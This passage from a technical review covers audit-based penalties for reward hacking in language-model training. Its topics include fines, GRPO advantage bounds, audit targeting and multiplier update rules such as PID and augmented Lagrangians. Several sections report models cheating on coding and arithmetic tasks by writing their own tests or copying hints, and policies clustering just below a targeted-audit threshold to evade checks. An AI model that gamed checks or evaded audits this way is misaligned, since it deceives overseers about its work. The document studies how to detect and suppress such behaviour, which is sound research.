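| Random, 5%, true score but no fine | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Targeted, 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Every response, true score but no fine | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Auditing 2% of responses with a fine factor of 50 was barely better than not auditing. Across the three settings with random audits and fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Nearly all of this gain came between 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% required four times as many audits and raised the win rate by only 0.005, less than the variation between runs at 5%.

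The 2% audits halved the share of rent, but they also fed the true score into training, so rent is no longer an independent measure of quality. The judges saw almost no improvement.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. A response with one unit of rent above the tolerance has a 2% chance of losing 50 at an audit rate of 2%, and a 20% chance of losing 5 at a rate of 20%. The average loss is 1 at both rates, but the variance is 49 at 2% and 4 at 20%. The most negative advantage in training was −28.7 at the 2% rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined responses dominated each update. At the 2% rate, only about 10 responses per update were audited, and perhaps one of them was fined.

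More audits also add more true scores to training, which could improve the model even without fines. At a 5% audit rate, true scores alone raised the win rate by 0.014, and fines added another 0.029. No test separated the two effects at 20%, so the fines' contribution there is unknown.

This suggests that, with an adaptive multiplier, training may be much less effective if a developer cuts the audit rate from 5% to 2% and raises the fine λ/q to match.

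### Targeted audits and evasion

Wang and colleagues also tried aiming audits at suspicious responses. They scored each response with a second learned reward model, built on a different base model, and audited the response whenever the main reward model's score was higher by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that 5% of the starting model's responses would exceed it.

The win rate was 0.023 higher with targeted audits than with random audits at a 5% audit rate, but the 95% interval runs from −0.010 to 0.053. Targeting also used more audits than planned, because its audit rate rose to 8.2% as training increased the disagreement between the reward models. Per thousand audits, random and targeted audits raised the win rate by almost the same amount, 0.0028 and 0.0026.

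The policy can also learn to keep its responses just below a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of evasion with a method economists use to detect taxpayers clustering just below an income at which the rules change. They fitted a smooth curve to the disagreement scores and compared it with the number of responses just below the threshold. Targeted audits produced 3.7% more responses in this range than the curve predicted, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. The overall audit rate went up, so the policy didn't escape the audits on a large scale.

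Evasion would matter more if the same audits updated λ. Violations just below the threshold would escape the fine and be left out of the measured violation rate, so λ would fall. A small random sample would still detect them.

### The limit on a normalised advantage

The extreme advantages in that experiment were possible because the training method did not rescale them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, usually does. It draws K responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

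A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ,

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's K rewards. Li and colleagues prove that this advantage can never be lower than −(K − 1)/√K. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let e be one response's deviation from the group mean. All deviations sum to zero, so the other K − 1 sum to −e.
2. The squares of those other deviations are smallest when the deviations are all equal, so they add up to at least e²/(K − 1).
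3. The sum of all K squares is (K − 1)σ² by definition, so it is at least e² + e²/(K − 1) = e²K/(K − 1). Rearranging gives |e|/σ ≤ (K − 1)/√K.

For K = 16 the lowest possible advantage is −3.75, and for K = 8 it is −2.47. A larger fine increases σ almost as fast as it increases the deviation, so raising the fine soon barely lowers the advantage.

As an example, take a group of 16 responses to a programming problem. Four cheat and earn 3.5, and twelve fail honestly and earn 0.5, the rewards in Li and colleagues' LeetCode task. The auditors catch one of the four:

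| Fine | Advantage of the caught response | Advantage of each uncaught violation | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.68 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 6 | −2.25 | +1.75 | −0.25 |
| 60 | −3.74 | +0.42 | +0.21 |
| 600 | −3.75 | +0.27 | +0.25 |

Raising the fine from 60 to 600 changes the caught response's advantage by only 0.01. Large fines reduce the advantage of the uncaught violations, but a correct answer would earn the same 3.5 and lose its advantage too. With a fine of 600, a correct answer and a failure get nearly the same advantage, so the policy learns little about the task from the group.

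### Why inverse-propensity weighting fails here

Normalisation also stops inverse-propensity weighting from matching a full audit on average. Suppose only one of 16 responses cheats and the other 15 fail. If nobody audits the cheating response, its advantage is +3.75. If auditors catch it and the fine puts it below the failures, its advantage is −3.75, whatever the size of the fine. At audit rate q, the average is

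3.75 × (1 − 2q).

This value is positive for any audit rate below 50%, so no fine can make training discourage the violation on average at those rates. It is +3.4 at a 5% audit rate and would be −3.75 with a full audit. Li and colleagues give the same calculation for groups of two.

The results are a little better for groups with several violations. For a group of eight with four violations and four failures, Li and colleagues divide the total advantage of the violations by the group size. They get +0.468 without audits and −0.468 with a full audit. With inverse-propensity weighting at an audit rate of 28%, they get +0.016, so training still pushes the policy towards violations, but only very slightly.

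Without the division by σ, advantages are linear in the rewards, so inverse-propensity weighting matches the full audit's gradient on average. However, training is then exposed to extreme advantages like the −28.7 above. Li and colleagues add that gradient clipping and adaptive optimisers rescale the gradient, so the actual parameter update no longer matches the full audit's on average.

A multiplier applied to the reward before normalisation can therefore wind up even when auditors find many violations. Suppose normalisation limits the effective penalty in the running example to 15. If the gain from violating doubles, violations stay at about 1.8%, just as they do when λ is capped at 15. But here λ itself rises past 15 and, with η = 10, grows by 0.078 per update, reaching about 93 after another 1,000 updates.

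If the gain then returns to its original level, the penalty stays at 15 until λ has come back down, which takes about 1,400 updates. During that time the policy earns 0.133 per episode instead of 0.2. Capping λ at 15 would avoid the slow recovery but not the excess violations.

### Which responses to audit

Li and colleagues tested different audit designs in their LeetCode and arithmetic tasks, using models with 4 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models already cheated in about a quarter of responses when training started, and training ran for 40 updates. Audits covered at most a third of the responses that passed the weak check in LeetCode and 28% in arithmetic, except where a design audited all of them.

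The preferred design audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passing responses. A violation that is the only pass among 16 responses has an advantage of 3.75, while a violation that is one of 12 passes in a group that size has an advantage of only 0.56. Auditing a group with few passes can therefore reverse a stronger push toward the violation.

A caught violation must also receive a lower reward than an honest failure. If all the passes in a group are violations and auditors reduce them to the failure reward, every reward in the group is equal and the policy learns nothing from it. Li and colleagues instead set the reward for a caught violation as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. In LeetCode, this changes 3.5 to 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, which flips the sign of every advantage in such a group without changing its size.

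| LeetCode design | Reward for a caught violation | Violation rate in the last 10 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 53.4% |
| Random responses | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
| Random groups | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| Every pass | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% |
| Every pass | −2.5 | 0% |

The ranges cover three runs. Prioritizing audits of the groups with the fewest passes almost eliminated violations with about half as many audits as the random designs used. It did not measurably change accuracy on new problems compared with auditing random groups. With the weaker correction of 0.5, even auditing every pass left many violations in some runs.

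The measured violation rate also depends on what counts as a violation. In LeetCode, only responses that fail the real tests count, so a response that cheats and also solves the problem is fully rewarded. After training with random group audits, the models supplied their own test function in 98.6% of responses to the easiest new problems, but only 1.9% of those responses counted as violations. On the hardest problems, 94.0% of responses did so and 31.8% were violations. If a multiplier were updated using this definition on easy prompts, it would be based on a low violation rate even though the policy nearly always tries to cheat.

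These savings on audits also make the violation rate harder to measure. In the first five updates, 55% to 63% of audits in the groups with the fewest passes found a violation, compared with 44% to 46% in random groups. Inverse-propensity weighting can't correct this, because the groups at the end of the queue have no chance of an audit. An adaptive multiplier would need a separate random sample.

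### The cost of noisy corrections

In the arithmetic task, several designs suppressed violations, but they differed in how well the model learned to solve the problems honestly. The table gives one run of each, with the reflected reward of −0.8 for caught violations:

| Arithmetic design | Violations, last 10 updates | Correct, last 10 updates | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
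| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Same, advantages not divided by σ | 0% | 54.3% | 1,559 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting, not divided by σ | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting, divided by σ | 19.1% | 42.5% | 1,832 |
| Group-level correction | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Every pass | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

Inverse-propensity weighting suppressed violations much better without the division by σ, as the theory predicts. But over three runs, it was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than auditing the groups with the fewest passes first.

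The group-level correction is applied after normalisation. It computes how a full audit would change each normalised advantage in the group, then divides that change by the group's chance of an audit. On average, this matches a full audit even with the division by σ. Accuracy on new problems was still 8.0 to 11.5 points lower.

An actual full audit scored within about two points of auditing the groups with the fewest passes first, so the average update cannot explain this loss. In one run, Li and colleagues kept the group-level correction but gave groups with fewer passes a higher chance of an audit. This recovered 6.8 points of accuracy, which suggests that much of the loss came from how the audits were distributed and the resulting noise.

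Leaving unaudited groups out of training suppressed violations, but responses grew longer, and 34.4% of the answers to new problems were unusable, almost all because they hit the length limit.

The results at lower audit budgets are most relevant to an adaptive multiplier. When audits covered only 10% of the passes in LeetCode, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first no longer worked, and violations ended at 40% and 45% in two runs. Lowering the reward for a caught violation from −2.5 to −11.5 reduced violations to 2.0% after about 20 updates, but they were back at 10.2% by the end of the run. When the run was continued, violations reached 44.9% within ten updates.

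Multiplying the change in the normalised advantages by 3.1 worked much better, reducing violations to 0.04%, again with audits of 10% of the passes. This was a single run, but it suggests applying λ after normalisation, for example by normalising rewards and costs separately and then multiplying the cost advantage by λ. The bound of −3.75 would then not limit the penalty, although a clean batch would still provide no cost gradient.

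Before training, a developer can check whether a design's penalties are likely to be strong enough. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts, fully labelled the responses, and added up the advantages that violations would receive under each design. A positive total means that violations still have a net advantage. The sign correctly predicted whether training would suppress violations in 33 of 39 runs. But for the continuation with the heavier fine, it predicted a final violation rate below 10%, and the actual rate was 40.5%.

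### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and correct the policy's gradient instead. Their projected audit correction works as follows:

1. Training computes the reward gradient g as usual.
2. The audited violations give an estimate h of the direction in which violations become more likely. Each one counts in proportion to 1 divided by its chance of an audit.
3. The method removes the part of h that points along g, leaving h⊥.
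4. The policy moves along g − λh⊥.

Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction does not change how fast the share of accepted responses grows, at least for very small steps. If the weak check accepts every correct response, all accepted responses are either correct or violations. So if the correction reduces violations, it increases correct responses by the same amount.

In the language-model experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the weak check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when auditors checked every accepted response, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter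 of them.

Li and colleagues got very different results with the method on their arithmetic task. The original version ruined the policy in one step, so they adapted the projection to their optimiser. Violations then rose to 64.8%, while the same correction without the projection left them at 15.2%. They point out that the weak reward still reinforces violations at every step, and that the correction cannot act along the reward gradient. These results show that the method's success may not carry over to other tasks, but they don't refute Moya and colleagues' experiment, because both come from single runs of an adapted method.

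The projection can also prevent a rising λ from having much effect. If violations are the main way to earn reward, h points mostly along g, and the projection removes most of h, leaving only a small h⊥ for λ to multiply. Moya and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that h⊥ stays large enough throughout training.

They also warn that low audit rates give each violation a large weight and make h noisy. When auditors find no violations, as in most updates of the running example, h is zero and the correction disappears. Violations made up 30% of the examples that Moya and colleagues used to prepare their model, so auditors had many to find.

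## Update rules that steady the multiplier

Dual ascent sets the multiplier λ using only the running sum of past excesses. Most proposed remedies add a term that responds to the latest measurement or its trend. With only 50 audits per update, the latest measurement is mostly noise, so a rule that works well in a simulator can behave quite differently with so few audits.

The test case below is the running example with a slow policy (response time T = 50 updates). With step size η = 10, plain dual ascent makes the multiplier oscillate around λ* = 10, and each swing is about 16% as large as the one before.

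### PID control

Stooke and colleagues took their remedy from control engineering, where proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers are standard. In each update, their rule computes

Δ = p̂ − d,

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, p̂ − previous p̂)).

The proportional term K_P Δ responds to the current excess, the integral term K_I I to the sum of past excesses, and the derivative term to a rise since the last update. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives dual ascent with η = K_I. The integral term is necessary because only it can hold λ at 10 when the excess is zero.

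The proportional term adds friction. In the equation of Platt and Barr, it changes the motion of the policy parameters x to

x″ + (A + K_P ∇g∇ᵀg)x′ + αg∇g = 0,

where g is the excess, A the curvature and α the step size of the multiplier. The matrix ∇g∇ᵀg is the product of a vector with itself, so it can never reduce the friction. The solution stays the same, because the new term vanishes once the policy stops moving.

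In the running example, the friction rises from 1/T to (1 + sK_P)/T, where s = 0.002 is the fall in the violation rate per unit of λ. The oscillation disappears when (1 + sK_P)² is at least 4ηsT. For T = 50 and η = 10, that requires a K_P of at least 500. At K_P = 500, a policy 1 percentage point over the limit immediately incurs an extra penalty of 5, which fades as the policy returns to the limit.

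Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym with PPO. On a task where a four-legged robot has to press buttons among hazards, setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at four cost limits. On a harder navigation task, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. Proportional control reduced most oscillations to noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. For the same total constraint violations during training, the robot earned more reward with proportional control than with dual ascent at any K_I. On all four tasks they examined this way, the proportional term reduced total violations over most of the range of K_I, so developers can tune K_I less carefully.

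The cost measurements in these tests were much more informative than audits. A policy at the navigation task's limit of 50 incurs an average of about 50 units of cost in one 1,000-step episode, while 50 audits of a policy at a 1% violation limit find an average of half a violation.

### Audit noise in the proportional term

The proportional term copies the error in p̂ straight into λ. With K_P = 500, a policy exactly at the limit and an integral term of 10, the multiplier depends on the last 50 audits as follows:

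| Violations found in 50 audits | Chance | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 5 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 15 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 25 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 35 or more |

The standard deviation of the proportional term is 7, compared with 1 for the whole multiplier under plain dual ascent. A slow policy averages out most of this variation. In the linear model, adding the proportional term leaves the standard deviation of the true violation rate at 0.14 percentage points, so the damping has almost no downside. A policy that responded immediately would jump between violation rates of 4% and 0.4%, but it wouldn't need the damping.

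A less obvious problem appears when the same audits set λ and train the policy, as in the algorithm of Stooke and colleagues. λ is then high in exactly those updates that have a violation to penalise. When the audits are clean, λ is only 5, but there is nothing to apply it to. Averaged over the violations that auditors find, and leaving out PPO's division by 1 + λ, the multiplier exceeds its ordinary average by

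K_P(1 − p)/n.

With K_P = 500 and n = 50, the extra penalty is 9.9. The integral term offsets it by settling near 0.1 instead of 10, so violations still end up at 1%. But the integral term can't go below zero, so it can't fully offset the extra penalty when K_P is 1,000. Violations then settle at about 0.47%, and the policy gives up almost a third of the reward available at the limit. For plain dual ascent with η = 10, the same effect adds only 0.2.

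The developer can avoid this by computing the proportional term from the previous update's audits. The one-update delay hardly matters for a policy that takes 50 updates to respond.

### Smoothing the proportional term

Stooke and colleagues already smoothed the proportional and derivative terms in their experiments because the cost estimates were noisy. Sohrabi and colleagues made the smoothing part of the rule. Their νPI update, with e for the measured excess, is

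ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)e,

λ = max(0, λ_0 + κ_p ξ + κ_i × (sum of all e so far)).

The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old measurements lose weight in the average ξ. At ν = 0 the rule is ordinary proportional-integral (PI) control. At each update, λ changes by κ_i e plus κ_p times the change in ξ. If violations are still too frequent but falling quickly, the κ_p term can outweigh the κ_i term, and λ starts to fall before the policy reaches the limit, whereas dual ascent would keep raising it.

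The same algebra explains why momentum, which repeats part of the previous step, is a poor remedy even though it speeds up many ordinary training problems. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the two common momentum methods are special cases of νPI, and that positive momentum makes κ_p negative, which removes friction. They tested these methods on a small classification problem with a known solution. Momentum and Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, failed to reach the correct multipliers, while νPI with κ_p above 1 converged for some step sizes.

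Smoothing takes away noise but delays the damping. With K_P = 500 in the running example:

| Proportional term | Standard deviation of that term | Height of each swing relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16% |
| ν = 0 | 7.0 | no oscillation |
| ν = 0.9 | 1.6 | no oscillation |
| ν = 0.95 | 1.1 | 4% |
| ν = 0.99 | 0.5 | 19% |

At ν = 0.99, the average measurement in ξ is 99 updates old, and the term no longer provides damping. A value between 0.9 and 0.95 works well here because the delay it adds is short compared with the policy's response time.

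Experiments by Sohrabi and colleagues also suggest that the best ν depends on the loop. On their classifier with ten demographic groups, κ_p amplified the noise at ν = 0 and the multipliers became unstable. With ν = 0.99, νPI reduced the largest violation faster than dual ascent and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for dual ascent. Both rules ended with a largest violation of about 1.7%. In another experiment, they limited the share of active connections in each layer of an image classifier to 30%. Dual ascent overshot by 5 to 28 percentage points, depending on the layer. νPI stayed between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and its test accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 84.1% for dual ascent. When κ_p was raised further, νPI no longer overshot but failed to reach the limit. These experiments all use supervised learning, where the constraint can be measured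 on every example.

With a cost model, the proportional term needs fewer audits because it has to track changes in the violation rate, while the integral term has to get the rate's level right. A developer could therefore compute the proportional term from the cost model's average over all 1,000 episodes and the integral term from the audits. If the model overstates the violation rate by a constant 0.3 percentage points, the proportional term is too high by a constant amount, and the integral term offsets it.

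### Derivative terms and one-sided noise

Stooke and colleagues found that the derivative term removed cost overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. Without the max, the term lengthens the policy's response time from T to T + sK_D. Doubling a response time of 50 updates requires a K_D of about 25,000. A single violation after a clean batch would then add 25,000 × 0.02 = 500 to λ. A derivative term is therefore useless at this audit rate unless the developer smooths it heavily.

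The max in the derivative term also turns noise into bias. Stooke and colleagues included it so that the term resists increases in cost without holding back decreases. With exact measurements, the derivative term is zero whenever the policy is steady. With 50 audits at a 1% violation rate, p̂ fluctuates at random, and the max keeps only the increases. The result averages about 0.007 per update, so K_D = 500 adds an average of 3.4 to λ even when the policy is steady.

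The integral term can offset the derivative term's positive average as long as the integral term is above zero, but not when the constraint should have no effect. If a policy violates the constraint in only 0.5% of episodes without any penalty, the right λ is zero, but the derivative term still averages 0.004K_D.

Replacing the excess p̂ − d with max(0, p̂ − d) adds a bias of about 0.006, the same as in counts of hard violations. The integral term can offset this bias when the replacement is made in the proportional term, but not when it is made in the integral term's running sum.

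Smoothing p̂ with ν = 0.95 before taking the max reduces the bias from 0.006 to about 0.0009, because positive and negative errors cancel first. Smoothing after the max leaves the bias at 0.006.

### Scaling the cost gradient

The right gains also depend on the units of the reward. If all rewards are ten times as large, λ* is ten times as large too, and K_P, K_I and K_D all have to rise by the same factor. To avoid this, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by

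‖reward gradient‖ / ‖cost gradient‖,

so that both gradients have equal length at λ = 1. In a simple navigation task, they scaled the rewards up and down by a factor of 10, and the learning curves with this correction were nearly identical.

This correction fails when violations are measured by rare audits. If the audits in a batch find no violations, the cost gradient is zero and the ratio is undefined. If they find any, the rescaled cost gradient has the same length regardless of how many they find. The average penalty is then proportional to the chance of finding at least one violation, which is 39.5% at a 1% violation rate and 87% at 4%, so quadrupling the violation rate only about doubles the penalty. Using a long-run average of the two gradient lengths avoids both problems but adapts more slowly.

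### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian puts the damping into the policy's objective instead of the multiplier rule. For a constraint g = 0, the policy maximises

J_R − λg − (ρ/2)g²,

where ρ is a penalty factor. The slope of the last two terms is (λ + ρg) times the slope of g, so the policy trains as if the multiplier were λ + ρg. For an inequality constraint such as p ≤ d, the effective weight on cost is

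max(0, λ + ρ(p̂ − d)).

After the policy has trained for a while on this objective, λ is set to the effective weight and the next round begins. Between these updates, ρ acts just like K_P. It adds the same damping, and with ρ = 500, a single violation in 50 audits raises the weight by 5. Using the same audits twice also causes the same problem as it does with K_P.

Stooke and colleagues point out that the squared penalty and PI control produce different damping. The squared penalty adds ρ∇g∇ᵀg, as the proportional term does, but it also adds ρg∇²g, which depends on the constraint's curvature and can be negative. PI control avoids this curvature term and leaves the policy's objective unchanged.

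Some methods adjust ρ during training. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), which combines a learned simulator with an augmented Lagrangian, ρ never decreases. Each update multiplies ρ by 1 + ν, where ν is a growth rate unrelated to νPI, and keeps ρ at 1 or above. If ρ grows by 1% per update, it doubles about every 70 updates, and so does the audit noise in the effective weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* introduces ALaM, which raises ρ only when the measured violation exceeds 1/ρ, and only up to a maximum.

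For one constraint with a 1% limit and 50 audits, ALaM's test would always push ρ to its maximum. The measured rate can only be a multiple of 2%, so it always differs from the limit by at least 0.01. Once ρ is above 100, 1/ρ is below 0.01 and every batch fails the test, even one from a policy exactly at the limit. The developer would have to choose the maximum as carefully as a fixed K_P, or apply the test to an average over many updates.

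### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods assume that the next gradient will differ from the current one as the current one differed from the last. They therefore count the current gradient twice and subtract the previous one. For the multiplier, this gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(2p̂ − previous p̂ − d)).

Sohrabi and colleagues show that the optimistic multiplier update is PI control with K_P = K_I, apart from the floor at zero. At η = 10, K_P is only 10, which raises the friction in the running example by 2%. The optimistic update alone therefore adds almost no friction when the policy is slow.

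Moskovitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by proving that, in some games, one optimistic player and one ordinary player never converge. In the simple game whose objective is xy, such a pair circles the solution, while two optimistic players converge to it.

Their method, ReLOAD, therefore makes both updates optimistic. The policy's gradient comes from a value network, which predicts the future reward and cost of each action. ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network, evaluates both networks on the same sampled actions, and uses twice the current value minus the previous one. It also limits how far each update can move the policy. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the current policy and multiplier, not just their averages, converge when the policy update works directly on the frequencies of states and actions. The proof does not cover neural networks.

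ReLOAD converged on the two-state problem where dual ascent kept cycling. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested it on five simulated control tasks, which they chose because standard agents oscillate on them. ReLOAD ended with a better score than PID control and a fixed multiplier set to the average of the final values from earlier runs. The score was reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, averaged over eight runs. When the walker's height was limited, ReLOAD learned to move it forward on its knees.

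Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a simpler version that subtracts the previous batch's gradient. It worked almost as well in the two-state problem but much worse on the large tasks, where consecutive batches differ more. Audits would make this difference extreme. If the last batch had a violation and the current one has none, the simpler version subtracts the old penalty, which rewards that kind of violation. This happens in 24% of updates for a policy at the limit. ReLOAD avoids this reversal by comparing two value networks, but both networks have to learn costs from about one violation every two updates, and Moskovitz and colleagues stress that the method needs accurate value estimates.

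### A multiplier for every state

ALaM addresses a constraint that must hold from every starting state, not just on average. It uses a neural network to supply a separate multiplier λ(x) for each state x. A similar network that supplied a multiplier for each prompt would answer Pandit and colleagues' objection that the right penalty differs between prompts.

Ordinary dual ascent on such a network adjusts the network's parameters, so the multiplier at one state changes by an amount that also depends on violations elsewhere and on the network's slopes. ALaM instead treats the update as a prediction task:

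1. The method samples states and computes for each the target max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), where F(x) is the predicted future cost from that state.
2. The network takes several small training steps towards these targets.
3. The policy then trains for a number of steps on an augmented Lagrangian before the next multiplier update.

The paper proves that the multipliers converge, assuming that expected reward is concave in the policy, cost is convex, and the networks can represent any function. It uses the squared penalty because the penalty responds at once, while the multiplier lags as described earlier.

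ALaM stores a cost for every step and learns F from all of them. With audits, it would have very little data per state. If a language model's prompts fall into 100 equally common kinds, 50 audits per update cover each kind once every two updates on average. At a 1% violation rate, auditors find a violation of a given kind about once every 200 updates. The network would have to generalise from other kinds of prompt, which the paper names as a source of error because the network may penalise safe states that resemble dangerous ones. It may also forget valid penalties as the policy moves to other states.

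### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, extend PID control in two ways. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) groups everything that changes the cost, apart from λ, into one unknown disturbance, estimates it from recent costs, and corrects λ for it. The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target r that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to d. With J for the measured cost, the rule is

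λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(J − r) + (k_d + ω)(J′ − r′) + ωk_p ∫(J − r) − r″,

where k_p and k_d are gains and ω sets how fast the disturbance estimate adapts. Apart from the moving target, this is a PID rule whose three gains depend on one another.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rule with dual ascent and PID control on simulated driving and pushing tasks, using four learning algorithms. These are the results for the two that learn only from fresh episodes, as the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit:

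| Task and policy method | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, trust region | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, trust region | 64% | 49% | 34% |

For the other two algorithms, the gains on RacecarGoal were only 2 to 4 percentage points over PID. The headline 74% reduction in violations compares the best of three k_p values with a single PID setting. Removing the moving target raised violations from 33% to 65% in one test, so much of the improvement seems to come from tightening the limit gradually. Gradual tightening would also work with audits, since it requires only a schedule for d.

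The disturbance estimate would not be reliable with rare audits, because it uses J′, the change in measured cost, which has twice the variance of the measurement itself. To choose ω, the method divides changes in the cost's second derivative by changes in the cost and keeps the largest ratio so far. With batches of 50 audits and a 1% violation rate, two consecutive batches give the same p̂ in about 47% of updates, which makes the ratio's denominator zero.

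### Caps, leaks and restarts

A cap keeps λ from winding up when the policy can't respond, but it has to apply to the stored sum I as well as to λ, as the floor at zero does in the rule of Stooke and colleagues. If the developer caps only λ, at 15, while λ* is 20, the policy stays above the constraint limit and I keeps growing. When λ* later falls, λ remains at 15 until I has come down again.

A leak removes a small fraction κ of λ in every update:

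λ ← max(0, (1 − κ)λ + η(p̂ − d)).

Leaking λ towards zero at rate κ stops it from growing indefinitely and adds κ to the friction. The leak also supplies the curved term that the convergence proof of Liu and colleagues requires. However, λ now settles where the excess balances the leak, at p = d + κλ/η, which is above the limit d. Leaking towards a chosen value, such as 10, avoids this error if that value is correct.

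| Leak per update, η = 10 | Violation rate | Violation rate after the gain from violating doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% of λ | 1.10% | 1.18% |
| 1% of λ | 1.75% | 2.3% |
| 1% of λ's distance from 10 | 1.00% | 1.6% |

The last row is a compromise between an adaptive multiplier and a fixed weight of 10, which would let violations rise to 4%. Unlike the proportional term, a leak does not copy audit noise into λ. A leak of 0.1% loses little accuracy and prevents λ from growing forever after false alarms, but it reduces a large excess slowly because λ takes about 700 updates to halve.

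Dual restarts reset λ to zero as soon as the policy meets the constraint. In the image-classifier experiment of Sohrabi and colleagues, restarts prevented the overshoot but left the network with slightly too many connections. They warn that the method needs an exact test of whether the constraint is met, because a noisy estimate can wrongly show that it is. With a 1% limit, any batch of 50 audits that found no violations would trigger a restart, even if the policy's true violation rate were well above the limit.

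### Tests against dual ascent

PID control has performed less well in independent comparisons than in the original paper. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and dual ascent, both with trust-region policy updates, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, PID control had a lower average cost than dual ascent (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

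In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied the multiplier λ on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. They first trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ per task, ten runs each, and plotted final return and cost against λ. The value that met the limit rose with task difficulty, except on the hardest task, where it fell again. Above that value, returns dropped further, so only a narrow range of λ gave both high return and acceptable cost.

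Dual ascent matched the best fixed weight on the two easier tasks, Circle1 and Goal1. It earned more reward on Button1 and Push1, although training on Push1 had not fully converged. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to λ starting near zero, which lets the agent learn the task before reducing its cost, while a fixed weight makes it cautious from the start. However, the agent exceeds the cost limit during the early phase of training.

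They also found that return rose almost linearly with cost. A small error in a fixed weight can then change the policy a lot, as in the bridge example, which would explain why only a narrow range of weights works well. The near-linear relationship also means there is little natural friction, and a proportional term should help most when friction is low.

The next comparison was between dual ascent and PI control, with six runs each. The table gives the best return after the agent first met the limit, and the share of later training steps with too much cost:

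| Task | Dual ascent: return, violations | PI control: return, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 47.0; 44.7% | 47.8; 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.8; 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button1 | 5.2; 24.4% | 4.2; 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.0; 20.8% | 3.6; 2.2% |

PI control made λ much smoother on all four tasks, but costs near the limit were unstable under both rules. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains instead of solving it.

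Their settings limit what can be concluded from the comparison about proportional control. They used one configuration, with K_P and K_I both set to 0.0001 and a dual ascent step size of 0.035. By the formulas in the paper, λ reaches 1 after a summed excess of about 29 under dual ascent and about 10,000 under PI control. This difference alone could explain both the smoother multiplier and the failure on Goal1. The proportional term adds only 0.0025 to λ when the cost is twice the limit. Because K_P equals K_I, the rule is also, apart from smoothing with ν = 0.95, the optimistic update applied only to the multiplier, which provides hardly any damping. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values up to thousands of times larger than K_I.

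A policy exactly at the limit exceeds it in about half of all noisy measurements, so a violation rate of 44.7% on Circle1 is compatible with good control, and 2.2% on Push1 suggests a policy that stays well below the limit. Comparing rates across update rules also needs care, because counting starts when the policy reaches the limit, which happens later with a slower multiplier.

Spoor and colleagues suggest that a developer who cares mainly about the final product can ignore the swings and deploy the best policy seen during training. This is risky when audits are rare. Suppose a developer saves 20 policies that each violate the constraint in 4% of episodes, and audits 50 episodes of each. The chance that at least one policy shows no violations is 94%. The chosen policy therefore needs a fresh set of audits.

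All these rankings come from simulators that report cost at every step, as do the results for the new methods of 2026. Zhang and colleagues used tasks from the OmniSafe library, and ALaM learns from a stored cost for each step. *CSPO* used nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, five in locomotion and four in navigation, and compared its method with rules including dual ascent, PID control and an augmented Lagrangian. TraCeS is the closest test with scarce labels, but it used PPO-Lagrangian throughout and did not compare multiplier rules.
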